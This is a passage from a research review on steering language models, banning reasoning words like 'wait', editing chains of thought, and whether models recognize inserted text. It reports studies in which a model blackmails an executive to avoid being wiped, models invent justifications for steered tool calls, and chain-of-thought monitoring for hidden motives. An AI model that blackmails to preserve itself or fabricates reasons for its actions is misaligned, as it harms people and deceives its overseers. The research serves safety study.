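| Honesty, same push everywhere | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty, target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Honesty, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
| Compassion, same push everywhere | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion, target method | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Compassion, mirror method | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

Without steering, the model scored 82.2 percent on MMLU. The target method caused a large loss under honesty steering because its threshold led it to steer tokens that needed no correction. In Llama, neutral tokens, such as those in exam questions, fall near or below the honesty threshold, so the method pushed them too. With the same honesty setting in Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved the model's abilities. The mirror method also did less harm in Llama, as expected if it barely moves tokens just below the threshold. However, it restored less honesty, so some of its advantage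 may come from a weaker effect.

Eshraghi and colleagues tried skipping tokens at random. Their method, Bernoulli sparse steering, adds the vector at each token with probability q:

h′ = h + b·αv, where b is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 percent of the reduction in toxicity. Inducing emotions required steering more tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, steering about half the tokens raised the probability of fearful text by 0.11, while steering 87 percent raised it by 0.25. In the Gemma toxicity test, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of steered tokens.

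The steered tokens were chosen at random, not because they needed steering, so this result suggests that some of the steering was redundant more than that precise targeting helps. The main experiments also kept α fixed as q fell, which reduced the total push, so they don't show whether a weaker push at every token would have worked as well. The best α was higher when fewer tokens were steered, which suggests that frequency and strength can partly replace each other.

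### Unrelated features in the vector

Humorous and neutral replies may also differ in length, formality or use of evidence, and a vector for humor can pick up those differences too. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) found 15 such properties that steering changed unintentionally. Steered replies were more ambiguous and contradictory, for example, and offered less evidence. For six of the properties, the researchers built a second vector u and used it to cancel the change:

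h′ = h + αv − βu

The correction succeeded 78 percent of the time and preserved the intended behavior 93 percent of the time. This supports the explanation, but only for cases where steering had moved a property from one extreme to the other. The second vector can also have its own side effects.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, avoid the problem by acting before unrelated information mixes together in the residual stream. An attention layer's output is the sum of contributions from its heads. For each head, the researchers computed how much it contributes to the layer's overall vector for a persona:

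score of head i = (vᵢWᵢ) · v_layer

Here vᵢ is the head's difference of means, Wᵢ is the matrix that writes its output into the residual stream, and v_layer is the difference of means for the whole layer's output. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas tested, which ranged from humorous to evil. These heads, which Izawa and colleagues call style modulation heads, are in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. The repair adds αvᵢ only to their outputs. When the researchers instead set the high-scoring heads to zero in Qwen under a persona prompt, the persona faded sharply but coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable.

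Izawa and colleagues compared places to steer by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. The three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For humor in Qwen, steering the heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward step. In Llama, the three exceptions all involved inducing harmful traits, and steering the residual stream after the attention step worked better. They propose that steering the heads causes less damage because the heads carry less unrelated information. It may also keep activations closer to their natural range, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

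Text broke down sooner and more steeply when steering induced a trait than when it suppressed one. This fits the natural-range explanation, since a model seldom writes like an extreme persona but often writes neutrally. MMLU accuracy usually changed by less than half a percent, even where the text was incoherent. Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, found large MMLU losses, probably because they steered the question as well as the answer. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, which can be very short on a multiple-choice test.

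### Damage that builds up

One awkward sentence in a steered reply can lead to others, and later tokens also draw on the steered activations at earlier positions. A steering strength that seems safe for a single reply may therefore be too high for a conversation.

Herbster and colleagues tested this in 40 ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user sought emotional support. With the same push everywhere, coherence declined over the conversation, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 percent by the ninth turn. Both threshold methods preserved coherence, but only the mirror method kept repetition within replies stable. In 20 shorter conversations about honesty, coherence held up under all three methods, though the uniform push again caused the most repetition across turns. Avoiding unnecessary pushes therefore also seems to slow the build-up.

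Some of the decay happens even without steering. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) had a model write long stories by feeding its own text back in, with steering meant to make the storm follow a planned course on the Beaufort wind scale. An LLM judge rated 50 percent of passages degenerate without steering, 44 percent with prompting alone, 65 percent with constant steering and 58 percent with adaptive steering. Adaptive steering avoided about half of the degeneration that constant steering added. Another repair used a probe to detect degeneration and generated a new passage when it found any. This gave a 15 percent improvement on contexts that already contained bad text, while constant steering against degeneration made no detectable difference.

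### Crude tools or an unavoidable cost

Many of these repairs suggest that the damage comes from crude steering methods. A fixed vector moves every activation in a straight line, although natural activations may follow a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model whose predictions followed a number distribution with a mean between 300 and 700. Moving the activations in a straight line produced predictions far from any such distribution, while following the natural curve kept them much closer. SteerScope's better prompt had few side effects, which also shows that changing a model's behavior need not damage its text. *Steer Like the LLM* builds on this by imitating prompting, the approach behind A-PSR, though A-PSR still had more side effects than SteerScope's prompt.

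The opposing view is that moving a model away from what it would naturally write always does some damage. A prompt can reach only natural states, meaning those that some text produces. If a developer steers because no prompt works, there may be no natural state that has the desired effect, in which case better tools could not find one. The sharper collapse when inducing extreme personas supports this view, as does the fact that damage eventually grows with steering strength even under the better methods. The non-surjectivity theorem is weaker support because it concerns which states a prompt can reach, not text quality.

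Some directions apparently tolerate large shifts, so distance from the natural range doesn't fully explain the loss of coherence either. In the honesty experiment by Herbster and colleagues, the best target for s was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply, yet coherence was 87, compared with 95 for the unsteered honest model. Those standard deviations were calculated from averages over whole replies, which vary less than values at single tokens, but the target was still extreme.

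At moderate strengths, the evidence favors the view that crude steering methods cause the damage, because choosing more carefully which tokens or attention heads to steer reduced it at a comparable steering effect. At extreme strengths, the question is open. No experiment has measured the minimum damage needed to produce a given change in behavior, and prompting is a useful comparison only where a prompt can produce the same change.

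The repairs also overlap too much to show how much each cause contributes. For example, a gate that skips harmless tokens both keeps their activations in the natural range and leaves fewer errors to build up. To separate the causes, researchers would have to test the repairs singly and in combination, at the same steering effect. Izawa and colleagues leave open whether combining better choices of heads, moments and geometry would bring a larger gain. Later layers may also partly undo the shift, so its size where the vector is added is an imperfect measure of its effect on the output.

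Most of the tests use short replies from models with at most 70 billion parameters. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, notes that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single-turn chat, although the same models increasingly work as agents that use tools. A steering strength that is safe in chat may not be safe for agents, because one malformed command can make every later step fail.

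## Experiments that ban or insert words in the reasoning

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" just before they check a result or try another approach. An experimenter can ban these words, or insert a sentence the model did not write, and see whether the answer changes. Anyone can read such an edit, unlike a change to the activations, but its effect is hard to interpret. The answer may change because of what the edit added or removed, or because the model is continuing from text it would almost never have produced.

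### Banning the words that introduce a check

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested such a ban, called NoWait. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 32 times on the 2025 AIME, split its reasoning at blank lines and collected the most frequent marker words. Their list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "again". For each model, they then found every token that contains one of these words, such as "Wait" and "WAIT", and removed false matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". During generation, the software gives the remaining tokens a very low logit, which in effect bans them.

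The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the ban, averaged over five runs, and the change in reply length. AMC 2023 is an easier math competition than AIME. A reply that was still reasoning after 32,768 tokens counted as wrong.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
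| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and most of these differences could be chance. The ban shortened every set of replies and did not clearly lower accuracy. It did more harm on questions about images, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small vision model, wrote 40 to 60 percent less but became less accurate on all four tests, dropping from 34.8 to 27.5 percent on one of them.

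Skipping the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy much more than removing the marker words did. When Wang, Feng and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7 to 40.0 percent, though they also gave it a smaller token limit.

Some models did depend on the banned words. The ban hardly affected Qwen3-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). But the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models were distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches a model the form of the reasoning along with its content, so removing the words disrupts both. Size could also explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B was the largest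 of these models.

### Penalties and token limits

A penalty can be milder than a ban and can apply for only part of the time. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one to keep models working on an approach for longer, because they had noticed that reasoning models switch approaches far more often in wrong replies than in right ones. They had two other models judge whether the abandoned approaches could have led to the correct answer, and more than 70 percent of the wrong replies contained at least one that the judges approved. This figure is probably too high, because the judges wrongly approved about 18 percent of bad approaches in a check. If such errors were independent, a reply with ten bad approaches would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one that passed.

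The thought-switching penalty subtracts α from the logits of words such as "alternatively" during the first β tokens of each new line of thought. With the chosen settings, α = 3 and β = 600, it divides a penalized word's odds by about 20. On AIME 2024, the penalty raised accuracy from 38.3 to 44.1 percent for QwQ-32B-Preview and from 73.8 to 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

These gains may not have come from fewer switches. QwQ-32B-Preview improved most on AIME 2024, where its switching words fell from 16.1 to 13.9 per reply. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, they fell much further, from 21.1 to 7.3, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

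In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) effectively banned eight thinking-token expressions, including "wait", "okay" and "but", by applying a very large penalty to them. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that average accuracy on six math tests stayed at about 44 percent while replies became 31 percent shorter. However, the six scores they list average 41.5 percent without the penalty and 40.9 percent with it, and four of the six fell. A small loss is therefore more likely than no change.

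Ding and colleagues also report that failures caused by excessive reflection or cut-off replies dropped from 86 to 37 percent. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly, from 79.2 to 77.7 percent. The failure figures are presumably shares of the wrong answers, because the model got only about a fifth of the problems wrong. If so, failures of that kind dropped from about 18 to 8 percent of all problems, but other errors rose from about 3 to 14 percent. Presumably, many replies that used to run out of tokens now reached a wrong answer.

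Token limits complicate this result. Ding and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per reply, and the unsteered replies to AIME 2024 averaged 7,410, so many of them must have hit the limit. Under a tight limit, a ban raises accuracy somewhat by letting more replies finish, which can hide damage to the reasoning. NoWait's limit was four times as high, and the distilled models tested there clearly lost accuracy. The tighter limit may be why the same kind of ban looked almost harmless in an even smaller distilled model.

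One "wait" also tends to make others more likely. Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into 100 replies that had contained none, and the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Banning the word therefore blocks individual checks and also removes the context that makes later checks likely.

### Checking in other words

If banning "wait" leaves accuracy almost unchanged, either the checks were useless or the model still makes them in other words. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried to find out by comparing a ban with an instruction. The instruction told the model to use formal, objective language and listed the words to avoid. Their list is broader than NoWait's and includes "I", "we", "let" and "maybe". They tested two distilled models and report accuracy in percent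 for a single reply:

| Test | 1.5B: normal | 1.5B: instruction | 1.5B: ban | 7B: normal | 7B: instruction | 7B: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

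The gains are hard to interpret because each reply could have at most 4,096 tokens. The smaller model scored 7.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten options, which suggests that many of its replies never reached an answer. If so, anything that shortens the reasoning would help. On the math tests, the smaller model lost accuracy under both interventions, though its drop from 15.1 to 6.7 percent on AIME amounts to only two or three problems.

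As a control, Yu and colleagues suppressed ordinary words instead of markers. In every comparison, accuracy was lower than when they suppressed the markers, by up to 7 points. This is a weak test of how much the markers matter, because the control lists include words such as "first", "total", "value" and "result", which are needed to set out a calculation.

To see whether the models still checked their work under the ban, Yu and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether each reply verified or reconsidered anything. On GSM8K, almost all of the larger model's replies that had contained checks without the ban still contained them with it. In one reply the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer from 170 to 350. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe a similar case under NoWait, in which Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid root and tested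 its solution in the original equations, but no longer worked through the same algebra five times.

The instruction had nearly the opposite effect. On GSM8K, most of the larger model's replies that had included checks no longer did. On MMLU-Pro, the models sometimes wrote "wait" more often with the instruction than without it. Counting marker words is thus a poor way to measure checking, since an intervention can reduce either one without the other. The larger model's GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.5 points under the instruction and 1.7 points under the ban. The larger drop under the instruction would make sense if some of the lost checks had been catching errors.

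### Asking a model to avoid words

Other experiments confirm that asking a model to reason differently affects its reasoning much less than a ban or penalty does. Wang, Liu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its switching words fell from 13.8 to 12.0 per reply, and its accuracy dropped by 1.4 points. With the penalty, switching words fell to 5.7 and accuracy rose by one point.

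Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found that models largely fail to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning but readily follow such instructions in their final answers. This failure is useful for oversight, because people who monitor a model's reasoning want it to stay informative even when the model has a motive to hide something. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) looked for the cause in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. They used eight instructions. Two told the model to avoid something (first-person expressions or a given word), and the rest asked for an addition or a change of style, such as numbered sentences or capital letters. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.078 for Qwen3-32B and 0.029 for OLMo-3.1-32B. The much larger GLM-5.2 reached about 0.50.

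Much of the problem is the first word. Both 32-billion-parameter models began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 98 percent of the time, whatever the instruction. The instructions made suitable openings more likely, but in four tasks where the first token already shows whether a model complies, the combined probability of all suitable tokens stayed below 0.25 percent. When Van Deventer and colleagues banned "Okay" and "Alright" at the first position only, the rest of the reasoning changed too, and average compliance rose to 0.254 in Qwen and 0.225 in OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it further, to 0.490 and 0.374.

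This remedy worked mainly for additions and changes of style. Prefilling the reasoning with compliant text also helped with those, but it had little effect on whether a model left out a given word. An opening that merely lacks a word gives the model almost no pattern to continue, unlike one in capital letters. Among twelve models, those that were good at one kind of avoidance tended to be good at the other (a correlation of 0.74), but slightly worse than average at additions and style. An experimenter who needs to keep a word out of the reasoning therefore can't rely on asking the model to avoid it, even if the model follows other instructions about its style.

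### Resampling the chain of thought

One way to test whether a model's reasoning matters is to insert a sentence into it, such as an objection when the model is about to do something harmful, and see whether the model changes course. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show that the result depends heavily on where the objection comes from.

Macar and colleagues tested a model in two scenarios. In the first, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is about to wipe it. It also finds emails showing that he is having an affair, and some chains of thought end in blackmail. In the second, the model may expose private information by whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the reasoning that express doubt, raise an ethical concern, suggest an alternative or call for a pause. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and copied others from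 a different model or from the same model's reasoning in another context.

They compared these foreign sentences with resampled ones, which the model itself produces at the point of the edit:

1. Keep the chain of thought up to the chosen point and delete the rest.
2. Have the model write a batch of possible next sentences from there.
3. Keep those that express the intended meaning, such as doubt. Software measures this by turning each sentence into a vector and comparing the vectors.
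4. Let the model continue from a chosen sentence to the end, and repeat this many times.
5. Compare how often the continuations end in blackmail with and without the new sentence.

Repetition matters because runs differ even without an edit. If a model blackmails in half of all continuations from some point, a single edited run without blackmail doesn't show that the edit had an effect. Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations to measure the importance of individual sentences, and even with that many, a rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

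Foreign sentences changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior entirely. Macar and colleagues explain that foreign sentences often don't fit their surroundings, so the model ignores or soon overwrites them. Their figures for the text immediately around the insertion make the picture more complicated:

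| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. Models ignored foreign sentences only 14 to 28 percent of the time, and usually changed their plan at first. In the blackmail scenario, foreign sentences initially changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones did. The large difference in final outcomes must therefore arise mostly later, when the model returns to its earlier plan, or from the kind of change the sentence causes.

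An inserted sentence can change the model's plan without improving it. In one example, the model had noted that only the executive could start the wipe. After the human-written question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" was inserted, it considered telling others about his affair so that they would remove him before he could start it. If some insertions make blackmail less likely and others make it more likely, the average effect can be near zero even though many of them had an effect.

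The model receives only tokens, with no record of who wrote them, so the advantage of resampled sentences must come from their wording. For example, they may refer to the details under discussion. An experimenter could write an equally effective sentence by hand, but could not tell in advance which wording would work.

Deleting a step from the reasoning raises a related difficulty, because the model may write the same idea again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues handle this by resampling again each time similar content returns, until it stays away. They call the number of rounds the resilience of the sentence. They then compute its importance from those continuations in which the content never returns:

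importance = divergence of (outcomes without the content) from (outcomes with the sentence kept)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over six kinds of outcome, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had higher importance. A simpler calculation, which ignored whether the content came back, had given all types of sentence roughly the same importance. The bans on "wait" face the same difficulty, because the model can still check its reasoning without using the word.

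Foreign text can also have a lasting effect if there is enough of it and it reads naturally. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. From 40 questions on which this hint worked, they took chains of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from each question, inserted the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The model chose the wrong answer more often as they inserted more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. The bias was spread over many small choices, such as which facts to recall, and no single sentence was enough to make the model start its reasoning again.

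### Recognizing inserted text

A model might also discount an inserted passage because it recognizes that it did not write the passage. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, so that a model would have no moral reason to object. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether indie games or blockbuster games are better. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions for which the model made the same choice in all seven rewordings.

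They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice into the model's turn. The text was a stretch of reasoning, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice, and afterwards asked it whether it had written all the text in its turns.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 percent of the texts that opposed its preference and never flagged its own text. It did best on inserted reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues put this reasoning in the visible reply because they could not edit the model's hidden reasoning. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing. For these figures, the models answered immediately, without reasoning first. With the strongest prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 95 percent of inserted reasoning. Warning models about possible insertions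 before they replied also raised detection, but it made them flag more of their own text.

Whether a model recognized inserted text had little to do with whether it reverted to its usual choice. Across all models and types of insertion, the correlation between detection accuracy and reverting was only 0.08. When the inserted text opened the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it but still went along with it in 28 percent of trials. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, the model reverted without flagging anything in 25 percent of trials.

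Flagging and reverting also depend on different cues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had other models rewrite the inserted texts in those models' own styles while keeping the arguments. This multiplied the odds of flagging by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no consistent effect on reverting. The odds of reverting were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model, when the text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose flagging depended on the direction of the argument and not on style.

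A model that still tends strongly toward its usual answer can therefore return to it, whether or not it has recognized the text as foreign. This may also be what happened in the blackmail scenario, where inserted objections had little lasting effect. Models also rarely mention foreign text unless someone asks. In a separate test with altered conversations, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues told 14 models to continue, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on a replaced reply without prompting.

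In more realistic tests, recognition is hard to distinguish from other reactions. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of inserted transcripts in which an assistant misbehaves, but the test had no transcripts of its own misbehavior for comparison, so it may have been rejecting the conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on a set of programming tasks. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its verdict. Removing the tags changed the results considerably, so experimenters who insert text need to check the raw input for such traces.

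### What an unnatural edit can show

The written steps in a chain of thought may strongly influence the answer even when editing them leaves it unchanged. According to *Thought Branches*, a model can respond to an inserted sentence it didn't write and then return to its earlier reasoning. Before treating an unchanged answer as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, a researcher should check whether the model restated any deleted content, and repeat the test with sentences the model could have written itself.

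A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because bans are unnatural edits, though each one is small. In the 100 replies that used "wait" most, Ding and colleagues found that the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 at the places where it wrote it. Banning it there multiplies the probability of every other token by about eight. After dozens of such steps, the model is continuing from a text it would very rarely have written, and this alone could cause errors. The distilled models could therefore have lost accuracy under NoWait because the text was unfamiliar as well as because checks were missing. A ban that leaves accuracy intact is easier to interpret, provided the token limit is generous. It shows that the model could solve those problems without the banned words, but the model may still have checked its work.

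Resampling avoids unfamiliar text, but it can only test sentences that the model sometimes writes. If thousands of samples contain no objection to blackmail, researchers have to insert one to see how the model responds. Many safety tests also need inserted text, because they start the model in the middle of misbehavior that it would almost never begin by itself. The best available control is in *Prefill Awareness*, which inserts text both for and against the model's usual choice and varies the text's style independently. It also records whether the model flags the text separately from whether it reverts to its usual choice.

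## What steered models write as their reasons

An experimenter can steer a model's activations toward one answer without editing its text, then read the reasons the model writes. An explanation that relies on something other than the steering is suspect, but it could still be partly true, because steering may change the answer by first changing the reasoning.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

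In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) first tested whether models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no questions. They ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the residual stream at the final colon.

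For each task, they used 500 training questions to compute the average activation before a "yes" answer and subtracted the average before a "no" answer. The resulting direction, w, also serves as a probe, which scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between w and the activation at the colon. The table shows the probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and how much written reasoning helped one of the models.

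| Task | Gemma 2 9B, no reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning | Probe AUC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is the statement about sports plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.69–0.88 |

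The probes were weakest on logic, the task where reasoning helped this model most. There the models apparently worked out part of the answer as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. This shows that the models usually didn't need their reasoning to reach their answers, though they may still have used it when they had it. When the researchers substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52 to 78 percent of the answers about anachronisms changed, depending on the model. The early answer is therefore a strong default, but contrary reasoning can override it.

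### Steering toward a wrong answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by adding αw to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they pushed it toward the opposite answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

Steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random vectors did. The flip rate for random vectors tended to level off near 50 percent at high strengths, as one would expect from a model guessing between two options. The gap between w and random vectors was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less. At high strengths, many replies no longer contained a readable answer.

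In one example, the model was asked whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. Without steering, it began from a true statement and correctly answered no. When steered toward "yes" at a strength of 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence is plausible.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning behind flipped answers contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The two judgments give four categories. The counts come from a random sample of 200 judged replies.

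| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation: 47 | Hallucination: 108 |

The Messi reply is a confabulation. In a case of non-entailment, a model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected that same statement. Hallucination here means reasoning that shows both confabulation and non-entailment, which is narrower than the usual sense.

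Every judged answer was wrong, so its reasoning had to contain a false premise, a faulty inference or both, and the five "sound" labels must be errors by the judge. The experiment adds the split among the other three categories. More than half of the sample was labelled hallucination, so incoherent reasoning was more common than a neat false justification, and its share grew with steering strength. A second run of the judge gave the same label in 81.5 percent of cases, which measures only the judge's consistency. The researchers judged only steered replies, so the counts don't show whether ordinary mistakes have a different mix of faults.

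The confabulation label describes the text and does not establish how the model reached its answer. In some outputs, the vector may have led the model to write a false premise, which then led it to the wrong answer. In those cases the written steps did lead to the conclusion. When Cox and colleagues translated the directions into the tokens each one favors, they often found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A vector that makes things in general seem plausible could also make a false premise about Messi seem plausible.

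Cox and colleagues reply that non-entailment shows that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning, since the premises stay correct while the answer changes. However, they also added the vector at the tokens that state the final answer, so it may simply have favored "yes" or "no" there. Switching the vector off before the final sentence would help separate the two explanations, but they leave that to future work.

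### Steering the decision to use a tool

The same question arises when a model chooses an action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, call a tool, meaning an outside function such as a weather lookup. Both benchmarks used in the study include requests that no available tool can fulfill. A probe applied just before the first token of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

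The steering vector was again a difference of means, the mean activation before a tool call minus the mean activation before a decision not to call. The researchers added it to push models toward a call and subtracted it to push them away, and they used 100 test cases for each setting. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the highest steering strength. Qwen3-4B can run with or without a thinking phase.

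| Model and benchmark | Toward a call, thinking | Toward a call, no thinking | Away from a call, thinking | Away from a call, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62 | 29 | 49 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53 | 27 | 26 | 20 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21 | – | 11 | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79 | – | 58 | – |

Esakkiraja and colleagues summarize the range of flip rates as 7 to 79 percent. As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no decisions. This control is stricter than a random vector because the direction represents something in the model, although they tested only one such direction. The result also suggests that the flips in the main experiment did not come from general damage, unlike some in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

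Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When it successfully moved GLM-Z1-9B away from making a tool call on BFCL, the average length rose from 623 to 1,261 tokens. Reasoning also more than doubled in some groups where the model kept its decision. In one such case, a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, and the steered model wrote at length about whether the tool accepts states or only cities, then made the same call it had made without steering.

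In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the decisions that steering flipped had longer reasoning before steering, on average, than those that held. When Qwen3-4B was pushed toward a call on When2Call, its unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for decisions that flipped and 158 for those that held. Steering may therefore work mostly on decisions that were already close.

One user asked "play baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it again wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

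Two LLM judges compared each steered reply with its unsteered counterpart and chose one of six descriptions. I count only the flipped decisions where both judges agreed.

Pushes toward a call gave 161 cases. In 108 of them, the model invented support, such as a missing parameter or a wish the user had not expressed. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. Pushes away from a call gave 88 cases, and the model invented support in only 4. In most of the rest, it hedged at length, wavered, or argued smoothly for the other decision.

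Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models often rationalize a steered decision instead of resisting it. The difference between the two directions suggests that some of the invention may also come from the action itself, much as a cheerful summary of a grim article needs invented facts. A model that calls a tool without the required information has to make that information up, while a model that declines can ask for it. The judges also knew which reply was steered and in which direction, and this could have influenced their choices.

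### Why reasoning models gave opposite results

When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, steering flipped barely more answers than random vectors did. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, and even there steering had little effect. They suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly in the chain of thought. In Qwen3-4B, however, the thinking phase made decisions easier to flip.

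The models' designs may explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. Cox and colleagues used their usual method on it, so their result may be due more to an unsuitable method than to a property of reasoning models.

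The tasks also differ. Cox and colleagues tried to overturn correct answers to questions of fact, logic and social norms, while a decision about a tool often depends on how the model interprets a vague request. Reasoning can more easily correct a wrong answer about Messi than settle whether a user left out something essential.

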